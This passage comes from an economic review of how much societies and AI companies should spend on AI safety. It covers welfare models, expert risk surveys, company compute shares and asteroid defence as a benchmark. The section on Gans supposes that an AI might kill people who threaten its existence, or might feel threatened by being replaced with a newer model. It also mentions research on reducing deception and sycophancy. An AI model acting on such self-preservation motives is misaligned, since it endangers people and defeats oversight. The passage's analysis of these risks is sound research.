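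| Tax on AI output, or "token tax" | Equal cash payments | Almost none |

The permits come from the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would cap total production of compute and robots and pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". A token tax helps less over time, because hardware becomes the bottleneck and AI software earns a shrinking share of income. Universal basic capital grows with the economy automatically, whereas owners could lobby to hold down a cash payment. But universal basic capital works only if people can't sell their claims, because otherwise ownership would become concentrated again.

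Growiec and colleagues also say that an equal payment doesn't by itself change inequality, so the important question is which tax pays for it. An equal payment does leave gaps in dollars unchanged, but it reduces inequality relative to average income, which is the measure they use. If incomes are 1 and 3 and everyone gets 2 more, the richer person goes from having three times as much as the poorer one to 1.7 times as much. Their model leaves open how much a society should value equality, so it can be used to rank policies by their effect but not to determine how large a transfer should be.

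Universal basic compute would give people compute instead of money. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested on the All-In podcast in 2024 that everyone might receive a share of a future model's compute, which they could use, resell or donate. There seems to be no formal model of this proposal, but Song's comparison of cash with goods comes close. Cash of equal value is at least as good for the recipient, who can spend it on compute or on something more urgent. Compute that people can't resell is the cheapest way to guarantee that everyone uses some minimum amount. Altman's version lacks that guarantee because it allows resale, which makes it much more like cash.

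A government could also give everyone an equal number of points to spend only on compute. Song shows that this maximises total utility only if everyone puts the same weight on compute. If one person's weight is three times another's, giving them equal points loses as much utility as destroying 12 percent of the compute. If the government instead sold compute to the highest bidder, a rich person with a trivial use could outbid a poor person with an important one.

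*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) estimates how large an equal share of compute might be by dividing the electricity that American AI might use in 2028, at the top of the projected range, among the world's population. At 2024 efficiency, each person's share would produce 225,000 tokens (fragments of words) a day, or about 169,000 words, if none of the electricity went to training. Actual use in mid-2024 was about 125 tokens per person a day. The electricity would cost roughly $3 per person a year at American industrial prices, though the chips would cost far more. The calculation has no welfare function, so it can't show whether equal shares would be best.

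Public compute already exists. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which pools publicly owned supercomputers across European countries. A 2024 amendment let it set up "AI Factories" that offer this capacity to European users for training AI. The United States also has public programmes, but users do not govern the resource in either case. These programmes are not based on a welfare model of how much compute to provide or who should get it first.

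Unlike the other proposals, the proposal for a pool of free compute for AI safety researchers is justified as a form of safety spending. If the researchers' work protects everyone, a planner should judge the pool by how much risk it removes, not by whether it gives more people access to AI.

### What a basic-needs floor does to a safety budget

In Jones's model, the average person can give up any part of their income for safety. If subsistence takes half of that income and only consumption above it counts toward utility, someone who spends a share x on safety has 0.5 − x left to enjoy instead of 1 − x. At θ = 2, this makes the last dollar of income four times as valuable. How this changes the best safety share depends on what the modeller assumes about the value of life.

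| Assumption | Equation | Best safety share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | e^(6.93x) = 4.23(1 − x)² | 15.8% |
| Floor, with the money value of life held fixed | e^(6.93x) = 4.23(1 − 2x)² | 12.5% |
| Floor, with the utility of the future held fixed | e^(6.93x) = 4.23(0.5 − x)² | 0.5% |

In the second row, a statistical life is still worth $10 million. In the third, people expect as much utility from the future as before, but each dollar they give up reduces their utility by four times as much, so the value of a statistical life falls to $2.5 million. The second row suits the United States, where the choices of people who already pay for food and rent imply a value of about $10 million. The third row better fits a country whose people live much closer to subsistence.

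All three figures contain Jones's mismatch of units. At a 5 percent risk, correcting the mismatch lowers the best share from 8.3 percent to 6.7 percent if the money value of life is held fixed, and to zero if the utility of the future is held fixed.

A budget can keep average income above the floor and still push some people below it. If half the population has an income of 150, the other half has 50, and everyone needs 45, a flat levy of 12.5 percent leaves the poorer half with 43.75 each. The richer half could pay the whole bill and still have 125 each. Average income is the same either way, so the two ways of paying are equivalent in a model with one average person.

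A floor also affects how much risk a planner should accept in return for faster growth. In the earlier long-run example with θ = 2, the planner accepts at most a 23 percent risk of extinction if people start at twice subsistence, 4.5 percent if they start at 10 times subsistence, and 0.44 percent if they start at 100 times.

Most societies contain people in each of these positions. The next table puts half the population at twice subsistence and half at 100 times.

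| What the planner looks at | Who gets the faster growth | Highest tolerable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average consumption | Everyone, or only the richer half | 0.87% |
| Average of individual utilities | Everyone | 11.5% |
| Average of individual utilities | Only the richer half | 0.26% |

Growiec and Prettner expect that their model understates the harm from misaligned AI because it leaves out inequality. In this example, ignoring inequality makes the planner too willing to gamble if only the rich gain, but much too cautious if the poor share in the growth. The large tolerable risk in the second row is hard to use as a justification for AI companies, because the example doesn't commit them to sharing the gains.

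### Income and the value of a life

Societies buy more safety as they grow richer, and the same effect makes the value of a statistical life higher in rich countries than in poor ones. Jones values a year of life in the United States at six times annual consumption. Under that assumption, the formulas give the following values for people elsewhere, with the American value set at 100.

| Income relative to the US | Money value of a year, θ = 1 | With equity weights, θ = 1 | Money value of a year, θ = 2 | With equity weights, θ = 2 |
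|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One-half | 44 | 88 | 21 | 83 |
| One-quarter | 19 | 77 | 3 | 50 |
| One-seventh | 10 | 68 | 0 | 0 |

A global planner who adds up willingness to pay would therefore give poor countries very little weight. At θ = 2, a year of life in a country with a quarter of American income counts for 3 percent as much as a year of American life, although extinction would kill people in both countries.

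The usual reply is equity weighting, in which the planner multiplies each person's monetary gains and losses by the value of a dollar to that person. At θ = 2, a dollar to someone with a quarter of American income counts 16 times as much as a dollar to an American. This removes the part of the gap that comes from poor people having less money to offer. The rest of the gap comes from the assumption that a poorer life contains less utility, and a planner who rejects that assumption can give every life the same value.

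The last row shows a problem with the formula. At θ = 2, the formula implies that life is worth nothing to someone who consumes a seventh as much as an American, or about $8,000 a year, and that anyone poorer would be better off dead. A great many people live on less than that and clearly find their lives worth living. Jones fitted the numbers to the United States, so they can't describe the whole world.

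Equity weights matter when one country pays to protect another, but not when a country pays for its own safety, because then they multiply its costs and benefits equally. A rich country that counted foreign lives at their equity-weighted value would find more safety spending worthwhile than one that valued them by what foreigners could afford to pay. The weights also favour having the rich country pay most of the cost.

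### The ecological objection

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) reject economic growth, the goal that most of these models share. They belong to the post-growth school of economics, which holds that rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth. They argue that extra income does little for people whose needs are already met, while economic activity remains closely tied to the use of energy and materials. They report that humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, which are estimated limits on pressures such as climate change, while billions of people still can't meet essential needs. They fear that AI developed for an economy that seeks endless growth would pursue growth at people's expense.

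They would replace maximising with satisficing, which means meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any one goal to an extreme. They draw on the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", whose inner ring marks basic social needs and whose outer ring marks ecological limits. For AI, this could mean "compute budgets", caps on data centres' energy use, or taxes on environmental damage.

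The welfare models already contain part of this idea, since a planner with θ = 2 gives up a lot of growth for a little safety. The Doughnut differs from them mainly by ruling out substitution, whereas in a standard welfare function enough extra consumption can make up for a warmer climate or a lost job.

However, a set of minimum standards has the same gap as the formula for 3 units of compute. It doesn't specify what to do when society can't meet all the standards, or which allocation to choose when many would meet them. O'Neill and colleagues say that satisficing involves more than reaching the minimums, but they offer no formula for the rest. They also don't estimate how much lower the risk from AI would be in a post-growth economy. They suggest that existing ecological models of the economy could be used to compare AI scenarios, which would be a good place to start.

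Economists often answer warnings about resource limits by pointing to prices and ingenuity. Litowitz and colleagues retell the best-known case, in which the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich in 1980 that the prices of five metals would fall over ten years, after inflation. All five fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The investor Jeremy Grantham later noted that Simon would have lost on four of the five if the bet had run until 2011. The bet also covered only metals that people buy and sell. A shortage of tin raises its price, which encourages people to use less, but no price discourages people from damaging the climate unless a government taxes the damage. Many economists would therefore keep the welfare function, include the damage in it and tax emissions. O'Neill and colleagues also support such taxes.

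The argument about efficiency is easier to test. O'Neill and colleagues expect a rebound, in which more efficient technology leads people to use so much more of it that total resource use rises. In Song's model, that happens only if a 1 percent fall in the price of the AI-made good raises demand by more than 1 percent. Gan cites short-run estimates for language models that are just above this threshold. Litowitz and colleagues also expect cheaper AI to use more energy in total. The price of a fixed level of AI performance fell a thousandfold between 2021 and 2024, yet the projections they cite put American AI's electricity use in 2028 at two to six times its 2024 level.

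## What surveys and actual spending show

The budgets in these models depend most on how likely a catastrophe is and on the share of that risk that safety work removes. Several groups have asked experts about the likelihood, but hardly anyone has tried to measure the effect of safety work, so governments and companies set their budgets without knowing how large that effect is.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

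The best-known estimate of the risk comes from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One of their several questions about extinction asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

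Jones's model uses the chance that AI kills everyone at the end of a set period, which is ten years in his baseline. Neither figure measures this, because the survey question has no end date and also covers outcomes that people survive. Another version of the question set a limit of 100 years, and the median was again 5 percent. Spread evenly over a century, that is about 0.5 percent per decade, far below the 2.4 percent at which Jones's baseline starts to justify any spending once the units match. If the whole 5 percent fell in the next ten years, the best level of safety spending would be 8.3 percent of GDP.

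The choice between median and mean also changes the budget a lot. A planner who thinks every researcher is equally likely to be right should use the mean, 16.2 percent. If all of that risk fell within ten years, the best safety budget would be about 21 percent of GDP. A planner who suspects that many of the very high answers were careless would stay closer to the median.

A forecast also differs from the risk that Jones starts with, which is the risk if nobody spends anything on safety. A researcher who answers 5 percent has presumably allowed for the safety work, laws and public reactions they expect. The risk without any of these would be higher. If a government cut its safety budget because forecasts were low, it could raise the risk, because those forecasts may have assumed the spending would continue.

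### Framing, funding and selection

Lashkari quotes two critics of the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He would prefer a careful analysis of the risks and of policies to reduce them. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, calls the survey part of a "well-funded panic campaign".

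Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, has received money from Effective Altruism Funds and from other donors who had supported campaigns on AI's existential risks. Weiss-Blatt names more backers in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, including the FTX Future Fund, which promised up to $250,000 for a rerun of the group's 2016 survey but collapsed with the crypto exchange FTX before it paid.

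Grace replies in Scientific American that at least one survey should ask whether AI researchers see existential risk as a concern, though not to the exclusion of other topics. She and her colleagues also checked whether some kinds of researcher were more likely to take part, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. The check can only cover traits the surveyors could look up, so it can't rule out that people who already worried about extinction were more likely to answer.

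Funders can influence the questions, but they didn't write the answers. The wording is a more serious problem, and it seems to have affected the survey's results. A third version of the question asked for the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcomes. The median was 10 percent, twice the median for the broader question, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a planner who used the higher median would assume twice the risk.

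Selection can have an even larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from Grace's. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60 percent range and the mean was 50.5 percent. The wording and date also differed from Grace's, but the main reason for the high answers is probably that these people had chosen to attend.

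Lashkari lists several other biases, including a tendency to pull very small probabilities towards the middle of the scale. Someone who believes the risk is one in a thousand may well report 1 or 5 percent. Jones's baseline with matching units justifies spending at a 5 percent risk but not at 1 percent, so this bias alone could account for the whole recommended budget.

### Newer estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and the public. The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, and covered two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

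| Median expert's chance of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures have dates, so they are easier to use than Grace's. If progress is rapid, they imply a risk of about 2 percent over the ten years from mid-2026. Some of the forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a catastrophe could reach this scale, so their answers already assume a policy response.

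People who work on AI safety at the leading labs often give much higher numbers. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic. He considers the risk from present models low, but thinks the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade is above 10 percent. Jones's baseline covers almost exactly the same event and period. Hubinger's estimate is one person's judgement, and his field attracts people who are worried about AI.

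The next table puts these estimates into Jones's model, with matching units and his other baseline values.

| Source of the estimate | Risk over ten years | Best safety share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' median, spread over 100 years | 0.5% | 0 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, rapid progress | 2% | 0 |
| Grace and colleagues' median, all within ten years | 5% | 8.3% |
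| Hubinger's lower limit | 10% | 15.8% |
| Grace and colleagues' mean, all within ten years | 16.2% | 21% |

The second row assumes the catastrophe kills everyone. If it killed only a tenth of humanity, each person's risk of dying in it would be 0.2 percent. The fourth row matches the 15.8 percent that Jones published for a 1 percent risk, so his headline budget is about right for someone who agrees with Hubinger.

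Other recent surveys don't produce probabilities that a modeller could use. In October 2026 the website Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether a self-improving system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 percent found this very plausible and 33.3 percent somewhat plausible. A respondent could call a risk plausible whether they thought its probability was 2 percent or 50 percent. In the same survey, 48.5 percent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

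Economists have offered even less. The Clark Center's *AI Risks* (2026), a September column from a University of Chicago centre that regularly polls economists, mentions the chance of extinction and then turns to overvalued shares. It draws on a poll of finance experts about whether the amount of money invested in AI endangers the wider economy, and whether the way money circulates within the industry increases that danger.

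Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* includes some of the replies. On the first question, Steve Kaplan and Loretta Mester agreed and John Cochrane disagreed. On the second, Darrell Duffie agreed, Jonathan Parker disagreed and Campbell Harvey was uncertain. A financial crash could do great damage, but the panel's views on one are not evidence about the chance of extinction. The recent polls listed on the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page cover subjects such as Social Security and defence procurement.

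### Gans's argument that the risk is overstated

Gans doubts a common extinction story, in which a superintelligent AI kills people because it believes they threaten its existence. He points out that nobody is slowing AI down, which he attributes to its being worth too much. People therefore have little reason to threaten it, and an AI that understood this would have little reason to kill them. By this argument, AI would become dangerous in this way only once it was no longer economically valuable to people. Gans worries more about the period before then, when AI is strong enough for malicious people to do harm with it.

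His argument works better for AI as a whole than for any particular system. Companies routinely replace valuable models with better ones, so a model that cared about its own survival could feel threatened by its owner's next product. The argument also covers only one of several motives, since an AI might harm people without fearing them, for example to get resources they were using.

Even so, it could change the best budget considerably. Suppose that the risk over ten years is 5 percent, that fear of humans accounts for half of it, and that Gans is right about that half. The remaining risk of 2.5 percent would justify spending 0.6 percent of GDP on safety instead of 8.3 percent.

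### How much risk safety work removes

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study by two MIT groups, a rare case of experts judging how well countermeasures would work. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three anonymous rounds, seeing their peers' reasoning before revising their answers. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. When they assumed cost-effective countermeasures, their estimates fell for every risk and only five stayed above 10 percent, though all 24 stayed above 5 percent.

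These experts evidently think that good measures would greatly reduce the risk but still leave plenty of it. Their answers don't show how much to spend, because they judged a package of measures with no stated budget, and the question assumed that the measures were worth their cost. The definition of catastrophe is also very broad. It includes both a million deaths, a loss of $10 trillion if each life is valued at $10 million, and financial losses of $100 billion, a hundredth of that amount.

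In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work as safety researchers. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. If this carries over to larger models, a given safety budget will buy much more research than it did before.

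Jones's formula requires the elasticity of catastrophic risk to spending, but the experiment measures how often small models fail particular tests. Suppose that doubling the compute for such agents halved the rate of deception, and that the risk from deception fell in proportion. The elasticity would be 1 if deception caused all of the risk, but about 0.04 if it caused a twentieth. Nobody knows which is closer, and the best budget could be very large or nothing depending on the answer. The agents also worked only on failures that could be measured, and the failures most likely to cause a catastrophe may be ones that researchers don't yet know how to measure.

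In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

In Gan's model, the hazard can be low either because capability is low or because safety knowledge is high. METR judged the risk low mostly because capability is low, which won't last. Its judgement gives no reason to think that past safety work has removed much risk. But it doesn't show that safety work fails, since a safeguard can't prevent a catastrophe that an AI model was too weak to cause. METR was also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Nobody can yet measure the risk reliably at even one level of spending, and estimating an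 elasticity requires comparing it at two.

The forecasts for slow and rapid progress don't show how a policy that slows AI down would affect risk. The median expert's estimate of the risk by 2100 is five times as high in the rapid scenario, but AI in the slow scenario has not become very capable by 2030. A regulated lab might still reach the same dangerous level a year or two later. It would be better to ask forecasters for the risk under two safety budgets, with everything else the same. Their answers would still be guesses, but about the quantity in the formula.

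### What AI companies spend

Estimates of the field's total spending go out of date quickly. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about $50 million went to reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Much of the work now happens inside AI companies, which rarely publish what they spend on it.

Anthropic has disclosed a little about how it uses compute. According to Gan, safety took about 6 percent of the company's research compute in one week of 2026, and paying customers accounted for at most 27 to 38 percent of its spending on compute. Research uses only part of the total, so safety's share of all the company's compute was below 6 percent and probably around 3 or 4 percent.

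That is somewhat less than in Gan's baseline, where safety gets 5 percent of all compute, or 9 percent of the compute for both kinds of research. If the true figure is 3.3 percent of all compute, safety knowledge in the model grows about 9 percent more slowly. The effect is small because half of the learning in the model needs no dedicated compute. The evidence is weak, since it covers only one week at one company, and the company decides for itself what to count as safety research.

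A small share can still be a lot of money. A company that spent $10 billion a year on compute and gave 3.5 percent of it to safety would spend $350 million, or seven times the estimate for the whole field in 2020. If the share stayed constant, safety spending would grow as fast as compute spending, which at Anthropic doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026.

Spending on AI safety is a tiny fraction of national income. The Clark Center's column quotes a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI investment will reach 1.8 percent of American GDP in 2026 and 2.8 percent in 2028. If 3.5 percent of that investment went to safety, safety spending would be 0.06 percent of GDP in 2026. Lashkari puts American spending on preventing climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 percent, presumably also of GDP, which is at least ten times as much.

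### Round-number targets

In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to the problem of aligning superintelligent AI. The pledge was smaller than it sounded, because it referred to the compute the company had at the time. If the company's stock of chips then doubled every year, a fifth of the original stock would be less than 4 percent of all the compute it used over the four years. If the stock doubled every six months, the pledge would come to about 0.4 percent. (Chips already on order in 2023 may have counted as secured, which would raise both figures.)

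OpenAI doesn't seem to have delivered even that. It dissolved the team responsible for the work in May 2024, less than a year after the promise. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received the 20 percent and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Outsiders could not check this while the team existed because OpenAI did not publish how it divided its compute.

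Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In Gan's baseline, where research of both kinds takes 55 percent of a lab's compute, a third of research compute would be about 18 percent of the lab's total. That share is more than the 14.8 percent that customers can fund at a constant rate within Gan's service budget, and less than the 25 percent in the AI Futures Project's example.

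Neither target came from an optimisation model, but a board or a legislature can understand them, and an auditor with access to the records could check them. It is unclear whether a model would currently do better. A third of all American AI investment in 2026, a larger base than the one Bengio and colleagues had in mind, would be 0.6 percent of GDP. With matching units, Jones's baseline gives the same 0.6 percent if the risk of extinction is 2.5 percent, but it gives zero if the risk is 2.3 percent and 2.7 percent of GDP if the risk is 3 percent. No survey is precise enough to distinguish these risks, so both supporters and critics of the one-third target can find a defensible risk estimate that supports their view.

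### What asteroid defence implies about the value of a life

The United States already spends money to reduce one extinction risk. Chevalier uses that spending to work out how much the country values a life in practice.

A 2005 law told NASA to find at least 90 percent of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, but Congress provided little money at first. Serious work on deflecting asteroids began in 2015, and in 2022 the agency's DART mission changed the path of a harmless one. Chevalier's calculation then goes as follows:

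1. An asteroid that could end civilisation strikes about once in 700,000 years, and one that could destroy a city about once in 20,000. The United States covers 2 percent of the Earth's surface, so it faces a yearly chance of about 2.4 in a million of being hit by a city-killer or caught in a global disaster.
2. She guesses that the programme has halved this chance, which is a cut of 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years.
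3. For 340 million Americans, that means about 4,100 fewer expected deaths.
4. The programme has cost about $3 billion, on a generous estimate, or roughly $0.75 million per life.

Jones's corresponding figure is $7.5 million, which is his usual $10 million minus the value of the ten years people live before the disaster. By this comparison, the country acts as if a life were worth a tenth of what Jones assumes.

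The calculation makes the cost per life too low because it treats an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed every American. If only the larger asteroids count, the programme avoids about 2,400 expected deaths and the cost per life rises to about $1.2 million, a sixth of Jones's figure. But Chevalier raises the cost by counting only ten years of protection, although she describes the reduction in risk as permanent. With thirty years of protection, and ignoring discounting and upkeep, the cost falls back to about $0.4 million per life.

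Dividing total cost by total lives also gives an average, while the best budget depends on what the last dollar achieves. In the invented example at the start, a planner who values each life at $10 million spends $300 billion and avoids 61,200 deaths. The average cost is $4.9 million per life, even though the planner has spent the right amount. Chevalier avoids this problem by assuming that every dollar of asteroid defence works equally well, and she says the implied value would be higher if returns diminish. She still thinks the country probably spends too little by the usual standard. That seems right, because returns would have to diminish steeply to explain a gap this large.

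The gap would matter a lot for AI. If a life in Jones's model were worth $0.75 million instead of $7.5 million, the first dollar of safety spending would be worthwhile only if the risk of extinction exceeded about 24 percent, instead of 2.4 percent.

### Why spending might be low

Before using that lower value, a planner has to decide why the spending is low. If people think extinction is less bad than the same number of separate deaths, that would be a reason to spend less on AI safety too. Chevalier's other explanations, that people misjudge probabilities or free ride, would not be reasons to spend less.

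The polling she cites suggests that people do care about preventing extinction. In a 2023 Pew survey, 60 percent of American adults called asteroid defence a top priority for NASA, and only 9 percent said NASA should not work on it. The budget's history also doesn't seem to reflect a stable preference, since serious funding arrived ten years after the law and it is unlikely that Americans began to value their lives more in 2015.

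Free riding can explain why most countries spend almost nothing on asteroid defence, but not the difference between Europe and the United States. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, but studies also estimate the value of a statistical life in Europe at about half the American level. Both therefore fall short of the usual standard by a similar proportion.

Opinion on AI is harder to interpret. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. About 27 percent said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. People who literally believed extinction was likely would surely rank AI higher, unless they thought extinction was far off or that no government could do anything about it. Those who called it likely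 may have been expressing unease more than estimating a probability.

Support for action also rises when a pollster describes a specific proposal. Common Dreams reports that 68 percent of more than 1,300 likely voters backed a bill that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Respondents paid nothing to agree, so the poll doesn't measure how much income they would give up.

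Poor understanding is probably a larger problem for AI than for asteroids. In February 2025, astronomers estimated that asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 3 percent chance of hitting the Earth, but further observations ruled out the danger by the end of the month. AI forecasters have no comparable way to settle their disagreements, and Chevalier points out that this leaves voters unable to judge whether a government is spending enough. She adds that in 2025 Congress and the president kept planetary defence in the 2026 budget while cutting spending on AI risk. AI is far more dangerous than asteroids on almost any of the estimates above.
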